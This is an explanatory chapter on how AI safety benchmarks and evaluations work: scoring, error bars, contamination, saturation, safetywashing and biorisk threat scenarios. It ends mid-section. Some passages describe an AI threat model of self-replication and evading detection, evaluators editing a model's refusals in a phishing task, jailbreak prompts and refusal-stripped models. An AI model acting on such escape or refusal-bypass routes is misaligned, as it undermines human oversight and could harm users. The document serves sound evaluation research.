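# Benchmarks and Evaluations in AI Safety: The Measuring Tool and the Full Assessment

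## What the two words mean

Companies that build AI models test them before and after release, and so do governments and independent researchers. Some tests measure how well a model writes code or answers exam questions. Others check for dangers, such as the ability to help someone break into a computer network or a tendency to deceive users. Most of these tests are called "benchmarks" or "evaluations", and people in the field often use the two words interchangeably.

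In *Safety by Measurement*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat a benchmark as "an individual measurement tool" and an evaluation as "a complete safety assessment protocol" that includes benchmarks. A benchmark is to an evaluation roughly what a blood test is to a medical examination. A laboratory can run the same blood test on anyone and compare the numbers, while a doctor starts from what might be wrong with one patient, orders several tests and reaches a conclusion.

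Grey and Segerie adopt this distinction only "for the purpose of this text". They acknowledge that usage overlaps, since benchmarks have been around longer and are still changing, and that a single benchmark with a thorough enough method might count as a full evaluation.

Grey and Segerie also list what makes a piece of work an evaluation: a specific property or risk to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to get from the evidence to a conclusion. This list is looser than their definition. A benchmark for reading handwritten digits has a property, a method and a final average, so it would qualify as an evaluation. The order of work distinguishes evaluations from benchmarks better. They say benchmark designers tend to start with what is easy to measure, while evaluators start by asking "What could go wrong?" and work backwards to a set of tests.

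### The parts of a test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), one of the benchmarks that Grey and Segerie describe, has all the usual parts. Its *test items* are 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. A *scorer* turns each of the model's answers into a mark, and for multiple choice an answer key is enough. A *metric* then combines the marks into one number, usually the share of correct answers.

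A benchmark's score is meant to reflect a *construct*, a property that the designers want to measure but nobody can observe directly. For WMDP, the construct is knowledge that could enable an attack. The designers could hardly publish the most dangerous questions, so they wrote about related topics, such as general viral genetics instead of ways to engineer a particular pathogen. A model that does well on these topics may or may not have the dangerous knowledge. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

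A scorer can also be a person. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals, later METR), tested "agents", language models with tools that let them act on a computer. Each task came with instructions for the agent, for preparing its machine, and for a human overseer who stood in for the outside world, for instance by playing the recipient of an email. It also had criteria for marking the attempt complete, partially complete or not complete. When the task was to list the ten most-read BBC articles, any correct headline from the BBC News homepage earned a "partially complete". All these procedures, from the choice of items to the prompting and the marking, make up the *evaluation protocol*, and changing it can change the result for the same model.

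Safety evaluators also need a *threat model* before they choose test items. It describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI. In Grey and Segerie's example, an AI model exploits security holes to gain computing power, copies itself onto other machines and evades detection. A test of whether the model can write malicious code covers only part of that sequence.

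*Elicitation* is the work of adjusting prompts, tools, computation or training so that a test shows what a model can do. It matters because abilities can go unnoticed for a long time. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recall in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. Earlier tests with plain prompts would have underestimated what it could do.

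A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. The ARC tests show that evaluators must act differently depending on which one they are measuring. In one task, an agent had to obtain a student's university password with a phishing email (the student had consented, and the overseers intercepted the messages). The underlying model refused ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Each time, the overseers changed the text, for example from "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and let the run continue because they were measuring capability. An evaluator measuring propensity would have left the refusals unchanged and counted them.

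Many tests mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. Grey and Segerie point out that a truthful answer requires both accurate knowledge and a tendency to report it honestly, so a model's truthfulness score can rise just because the model has learned more facts.

The last distinction is between a model and a deployed system. The model is the trained network. The system also includes whatever a developer adds to it, such as standing instructions, tools, databases to search, and filters on the output. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents out of three language models and three control programs, and they warned that their results described those agents and did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying models. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without such additions. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University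 research centre, also considers the people who use a model. One of its examples of a measurement is whether access to a model shortens the time someone needs to develop a plan for misuse.

### Where the words come from

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces "benchmark" to land surveying. A bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a level "bench" for a surveyor's measuring rod and served as the reference point for other heights. Computing adopted the word for tests that helped buyers choose a machine. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), customers in the 1960s and 1970s ran the same program on several computers to decide which to buy, and by 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs for this.

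AI research adopted the practice in the 1980s, after two decades of mostly unfulfilled promises. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for much of the work and could not easily tell whether anyone was making progress. It responded with the *common task framework*, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats as the groundwork of modern benchmarking. The organisers publish training data for one well-defined problem, competitors build programs to solve it, and a referee scores the programs on data that the competitors have not seen. As a result, Raji and colleagues note, experimenters who used to update their results twice a year could now run a test every hour. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the first widely used machine-learning benchmarks to the late 1980s, including TIMIT, a speech-recognition benchmark that came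 out of a DARPA programme.

Two later benchmarks became templates for the rest. ImageNet (2009) offered 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program had to name each photograph's category. MMLU (2020) tests language models with multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) count both as archetypes of benchmarking and explain that if every system faces the same conditions, a difference in results must come from the systems. Both are tools for comparing systems, and they worked well for that.

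The common task framework suited narrow jobs such as speech recognition, where one could check that the test resembled the real work. Researchers then began to treat scores on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as progress towards vision or language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent such general abilities. Their objection concerns the construct, meaning what the scores are taken to measure, and leaves the ranking of models intact.

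The tests that researchers now call "evals" arose in 2022 and 2023 from worry about large language models. Burden and colleagues give as an archetype a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and others on *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that the new tests should establish the extent to which a model is capable of causing extreme harm and the extent to which it has the propensity to do so. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few tests addressed harm on that scale.

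This was a new kind of question because a ranking cannot answer it. The best model on a leaderboard may be harmless, and once models are strong enough, even the worst may be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that does not depend on comparing models. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the ARC team she led, Beth Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether such systems are safe before they are released.

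The threat model in the ARC report was an AI system that earns money, buys computing power, installs copies of itself and changes its approach when a plan fails. Nobody could safely test that whole sequence, so Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks they judged easier. They were fairly confident that a system able to survive on its own in the real world would solve most or all of them. The four agents of 2023 completed only the easiest tasks, and the team concluded that these agents were far from posing this threat.

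Freiesleben and Zezulka have a compact formula for inferences of this sort:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions, and $I$ for the conclusion. A modest conclusion needs few assumptions. To infer that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind, we need only assume that it did not train on the test items and that they are a large random sample from one population. The conclusion about survival in the real world needs much more. It depends on the claim that the twelve tasks are easier than the threat, and on how close the agents came to the best that anyone could build from the same models. On the second point, the team expected that further training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents, and they said their tests could not rule out danger from agents in the near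 future. Much of the work in an evaluation, as Grey and Segerie use the word, is finding evidence for $A$.

### A convention, and what it separates

Other writers use these words differently. Burden and colleagues use "evaluation" for the whole field, with benchmarking and "evals" as two of six approaches within it. Of the more than 125 papers they surveyed, 72 fell under benchmarking and 13 under evals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term, but according to its glossary, "evals" in industry most often means benchmark tests. Under that usage, a company that had run only benchmarks could say that its model passed its evals. Laboratories, governments and laws have their own definitions.

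Not everyone agrees with where Grey and Segerie draw the line. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes that benchmark designers do part of the risk analysis themselves, with risk calculated as severity times likelihood.

The distinction is a convention, and a given document may not follow it. It is useful because people easily confuse a score with a judgement about safety. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer of safety benchmarks said it was generally unclear what a result means, since nothing definite follows from a bad score rather than a good one. Another worried that the scores give model developers "a false sense" of safety. Under Grey and Segerie's convention, the two compare as follows.

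| | Benchmark | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An ability or behaviour that designers can turn into test items | A possible harm and the steps that would lead to it |
| Object | Usually a model, under the same conditions as its rivals | A model or a deployed system, with the tools and users that the threat model assumes |
| Procedure | A fixed set of items and a scoring rule | Benchmarks together with elicitation, red teaming or studies of human users, and an analysis of the results |
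| Output | A score | A judgement about risk, with reasons and limits |
| Claim it can support | This model does better than that one on these items, and probably on new items of the same kind | This model or system, under the stated assumptions, does or does not bring the harm within reach |

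## How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark score comes from five steps: choosing a construct, collecting test items, prompting the model, marking its outputs and combining the marks. Every step involves choices, so teams that start from the same construct can get very different scores for the same model.

### From construct to number

Harmfulness is the construct that many safety benchmarks are meant to measure. Designers can't check an answer for harmfulness as they would check a sum, so they first have to decide what counts as harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks whose designers all started from large AI providers' usage policies, which forbid things such as fraud and malware.

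A benchmark's items are a sample of everything one could ask, and how designers choose them affects the result. HarmEval's designers filtered candidate prompts with an older program for detecting toxic language, so their set favours prompts that sound nasty. StrongREJECT's designers kept prompts with specific, checkable answers. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks, 170 of which test only for risks that the designers already knew about.

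Items can also contain unintended clues. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that identified collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy by detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain, and the program's performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images.

Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the wording around each item and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At most temperatures, a model can answer an item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Eriksson and colleagues cite work that found that small differences in prompts or formatting can change the results significantly. Evaluators sometimes change prompts and computation on purpose to raise a score.

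An answer key alone can't score free text, so designers often use a second language model as a *judge* and give it a written rubric. Features of an answer that are unrelated to harm can influence judges. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

For 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks, the main or only metric is the share of outputs that pass or fail. This metric counts an insult the same as a working recipe for poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

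A poor metric can spoil a benchmark even if the earlier steps went well. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. Its recall would be 1, because it would miss nothing. Its precision would be 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are in fact unsafe. That gives

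$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

### The uncertainty in a score

Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 items right. Its accuracy is 70%, but another 200 items of the same sort would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from an unlimited population of possible items. If $s_i$ is the mark on item $i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $n$ is the number of items, the mean accuracy and its standard error are

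$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

The standard error measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole population. Here it is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200} \approx 0.032$, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to either side of the score, from roughly 64% to 76%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving the interval takes four times as many items. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 8,000 items.

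Suppose a rival model gets 150 right, or 75%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. The interval around the rival's five-point lead would run from about −4 to +14, which includes zero, so the lead would be too weak to call the rival better. But both models answered the same items, and models tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller recommends subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. If the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to about 6 points either side of the lead and still just includes zero.

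The simple formula also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, one such benchmark, Miller calculated a standard error for an Anthropic model of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping. The formula also relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The 200 items in the example are near that limit.

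Designers often leave all of this out. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice, with up to 15 points for each. For 14 of the 24, the designers neither tested the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. For 17, they supplied no easy-to-run script to replicate the published results. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, came last with an average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Model developers report scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

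These ratings cover how well a benchmark is made. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether a benchmark measures its construct, because they thought that would take experts in each field, so a benchmark could do well on their list and still measure the wrong thing.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Two kinds of chance go into a score: which items the designers happened to pick, and how the model happened to answer them on that run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller separates the two kinds of chance. Let $x_i$ be the model's average mark on item $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its marks around that average. If the model attempts every item $K$ times, the variance of its mean score is

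$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Repeated attempts reduce only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, two attempts per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

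Whether that remainder matters depends on what the score is for. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two things the same percentage can mean: *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly these items, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all possible items similar to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

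If the model with 140 correct answers always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is still 70% give or take 6 points. Anyone who wants to know how the model will handle new questions needs the second figure. That includes safety evaluators, because real attackers will not restrict themselves to the test items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when it is unclear which has the higher generalized accuracy. According to NIST's own summary, *New Report*, this may be true of some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

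To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. A simple version gives each AI model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

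A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so the existing items provide information about items not yet written.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. The mixed model's extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, though the method offers some ways to check them.

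Chemistry questions had especially high estimated difficulties for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels, which ranged from undergraduate to expert level, were only weakly related to these estimates. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels are wrong even for people.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a task that asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. The averages alone would not show that an evaluator who wanted a firmer estimate would gain more from adding questions on the table task and more from repeating attempts on the logic task.

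### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of scorer. To measure how much that choice matters, Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model with its rubric, scale and threshold). They then scored the answers to every prompt set with every scorer, which made 25 combinations.

The researchers tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three were "abliterated" variants, altered to rarely refuse requests. The other six were popular versions that people had trained further, some for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so the model's behaviour could not explain any disagreement between scorers.

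| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average result on its own prompts | Share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 57% unsafe | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of help that violates policy, from 1 to 5 (4 or more is unsafe) | 2.5 out of 5 | about 29% |
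| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Specific harmful details | 20% unsafe | about 12% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | An answer that does not refuse and is specific and convincing | 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 | about 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 97% unsafe | 97% |

In the last column, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. A company could quote one figure and its critics the other, and both would be reporting a real measurement. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly everything unsafe on the other four prompt sets, so the prompts were not the main cause of the 97% figure.

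Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the two sources of disagreement across the whole experiment. When they kept the prompts and swapped the scorer, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points. When they kept the scorer and swapped the prompts, it was 9.9 points. They call this comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small. The caution is warranted, since swapping the scorer made the bigger difference for only 8 of the 13 models and the p-value was 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

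Strict scorers varied less from one prompt set to another. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least (0.056), while the HarmEval and StrongREJECT scorers varied about two and a half times as much. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to the toxicity filter, which selected prompts for their nasty tone even when it was unclear what a harmful answer would be.

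Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether scorers that give different levels of harm still rank models in a similar order. They ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated them. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated variants were always among the four least safe. The order varied more in the middle, where a finance model called WiroAI-Finance ranged over nine positions and two other specialised models ranged over six. Most people would already expect a model altered to stop refusing to be less safe. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between models in the middle, where the order depends on the combination used.

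The benchmarks also differ in how they define some harms. If two benchmarks both measure privacy violations, their privacy rankings of models should be more similar than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and for another harm, such as fraud. Only four of ten categories passed this test, all narrowly. Fraud passed, with a correlation of 0.842 between benchmarks and 0.813 with other categories within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.290 and 0.685, and political campaigning and hate did almost as badly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so "privacy" may cover quite different requests in different benchmarks. They describe this part as exploratory.

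The experiment cannot show which part of a scorer is responsible, because the judge model, rubric and threshold always changed together. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score also publish all of these details. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether "20% unsafe" means that a fifth of the answers were dangerous or merely impolite.

### Contamination and saturation

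A benchmark can also lose its value after publication. Once its items are on the internet, they may end up in the data developers use to train new models, which is called *contamination*. A model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Contamination can raise benchmark accuracy without changing generalized accuracy.

Eriksson and colleagues describe a check that Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2023 with problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. The two groups were supposed to be equally hard, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had memorized the older problems. Developers seldom report on overlap between training data and test items. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues found such reports for only nine of the 30 models they examined.

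One remedy is to keep the items secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme with datasets that model developers never see. However, outsiders cannot search hidden items for errors or for clues like the chest drain. Designers can also keep replacing the items, but Reuel and colleagues note that this makes results harder to compare.

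*Saturation* can happen to a benchmark that no model has memorised. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the best models apart by their scores and those scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, divide the gap by its standard error, and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

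$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the differences among the top five scores could be noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat a benchmark with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. For a benchmark with 400 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, using $\sqrt{400} = 20$ items gives an index of 0.96, which they label "very high". Using all 400 gives 0.44, or "moderate". When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. The link with age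 is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. They also found that private test items did little to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items, which is too few to settle the question.

The same thing happens to safety tests. Wang and colleagues gave 22 models a set of forbidden requests wrapped in a well-known *jailbreak*, a role-play prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. Eleven models refused every request. When the researchers averaged the results over three different jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. The perfect scores on the first version showed only that those models could resist one well-known jailbreak.

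### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

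Scores on several benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions, and 79% for MT-Bench, which rates answers by human preference. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could train a bigger model, see its ETHICS score rise and advertise the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

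Other benchmarks had a negative correlation with capability. The correlation was between −28% and −43% for resistance to jailbreaks, and −67% for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The correlation could also depend on which metric was used for a single construct. *Calibration*, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but a 20.1% correlation when measured by a metric that isolates the calibration error.

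A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. As Ren and colleagues also say, a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

The models in that study are now old, but later work has also found that the link varies from test to test. Safety scores in *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of models' tendencies towards dangerous actions, correlated at only about 0.10 with a popular ranking of general capability. Wang and colleagues, who tested models released in 2024 and 2025, found that the correlation depended on the metric. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16.

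They also found that different safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models on science questions, scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's scorer counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe partly because it is incompetent. Still, AgentHarm scores agreed well with resistance to jailbreaks (0.72, after an adjustment for capability). Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores should agree to some extent.

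Wang and colleagues found that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. In their first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The crossed study and *Safetywashing* also used fairly few models, 13 and 26 respectively.

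### What fixed conditions buy

With fixed items and a fixed scorer, people can compare models on equal terms. They can subtract one model's result from another's on each item, as Miller recommends, which makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. A harsh or lenient scorer also distorts a comparison less than it distorts a claim about one model. In the crossed study, the share of unsafe answers changed greatly from scorer to scorer, but Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed near the safe end with every scorer. A benchmark is therefore more trustworthy for showing a large difference between two models than for measuring how dangerous one model is.

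Fixed conditions also make a test repeatable. Developers can rerun the same benchmark while they train a model to see whether a change helped. Outsiders can check published results if they have the items and the code. Wang and colleagues found the weakness in R-Judge's metric by running the official code on models that the benchmark's designers had never tested.

Most benchmarks are cheap to run once built. Five self-described independent researchers carried out that audit, testing up to 22 models on four benchmarks through the developers' ordinary online interfaces. Costs rise when a developer uses a lot of computation on every answer. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

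## From a threat to a set of tests

Benchmarks are easy to rerun, but safety evaluators first have to decide which ones are relevant to a given danger. To do this, they need a claim about how much an AI model would help someone cause the harm, so that they can look for tests that could prove the claim wrong.

### Working backwards from a harm

One common worry is that AI models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of large AI developers, describes how its members turn such a worry into tests. With the help of specialists, they write threat scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the harm could happen. These draw on past cases and on forecasts of what models will be able to do, and they guide the choice of tests. (The Forum calls the whole procedure an "assessment" and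 keeps "evaluation" for a single test.)

"Help" is too vague to test, so the scenario has to specify who the user is and what that person could do without the model. Suppose the user is a novice who works alone, has almost no laboratory experience and can already search the internet. This person roughly needs a workable plan, materials and equipment, and enough practical skill to do the laboratory work, and must then find a way to cause harm with the result. A testable claim about the laboratory work might be that novices who use the model complete it more often than novices who have only the internet.

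The wording of the claim determines much of the design. The claim is about novices, so the participants can't be professional biologists. "More often than" means the test needs a comparison group, and "complete" means it needs a result that someone can check. The evaluators also have to choose a version of the model. If the scenario includes people who can get around a model's refusals, the evaluators need a version that rarely refuses, or they will mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

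Listing the steps also shows why one test can sometimes be enough to rule a danger out. Whatever the steps are,

$$\Pr(\text{all steps succeed}) \le \min_i \Pr(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds})$$

because nobody can complete the whole sequence more often than they complete its hardest step. If novices with the model almost never manage the laboratory work, their overall chance stays tiny, however good the model is at planning. The inequality is much less useful in the other direction. Success at the laboratory work would not prove that the whole sequence is feasible, since another step could still stop the attempt. It also assumes that every route to the harm goes through that step. If a novice could pay someone else to do the laboratory work, a test of the novice's own skill would set no limit on the risk.

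### Three kinds of capability assessment

The Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in how much of the scenario they reproduce.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release without special safeguards, the developer infers that the new model is safe enough too. If the older model needed safeguards and the new one will have the same safeguards, a similar score is also enough. This is the quickest kind of assessment because it mostly uses automated benchmarks, such as WMDP or LAB-Bench (a set of practical questions from biology research).

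Its conclusion depends on the earlier judgement being right. It also gives less assurance as models outscore all their predecessors and approach a level that would cause concern, because a small gain on a benchmark might then mean a large gain in dangerous ability. A model may also acquire an ability that the old benchmarks miss. The Forum gives the example of a new type of input or output that could help with laboratory work, which might justify a thorough assessment even of a model with modest general scores. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer yield useful information about new models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

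A *bottleneck assessment* relies on the inequality above. Specialists identify a skill that most would-be attackers lack, and evaluators test whether the model supplies it. They may use benchmarks, attacks by experts or trials with volunteers, and they often compare the results with human expert performance. If a novice with the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, developers can treat the bottleneck as intact. This assumes that people well below expert level pose little danger.

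Bottleneck assessments take more specialist time to find the bottleneck and to measure how well experts perform, and the specialists may still choose the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that attackers could combine two models with different strengths, or use tools released after the test, to get past an obstacle that stopped each model on its own.

In a *threat simulation assessment*, people or an AI model attempt a large part of the scenario with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. Nobody has to guess which step is the bottleneck, and the Forum considers this the most direct widely available measure of risk. Because simulations are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from current models in general, instead of before every release. Simulations can overstate the risk because the organisers usually provide a laboratory,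 materials and a clearly defined goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. They can also understate it, since a real attacker might have more time and motivation than a volunteer.

Developers can start with the cheapest kind and move on if it fails to clear a model, although in practice they often run several at once. Two of the methods they use depend on people. One is red teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, red teamers often imitate a particular kind of attacker. Red teaming is especially good at finding problems that nobody had thought to write test items for. Once red teamers have found a problem, a benchmark can measure how often it occurs. But an unsuccessful search proves little, because a more skilled or more patient team might have found something.

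The other method is the controlled trial. Organisers divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the AI model, and compare how well the groups do. Researchers call the trial an *uplift study* when the task is risky or stands in for a risky one. The claim about novices concerns what people can achieve with a model, and of these methods, only the controlled trial measures that directly.

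### A virology benchmark and a laboratory trial

Researchers have tested the worry about novices with both a benchmark and a controlled trial, and the results point in different directions.

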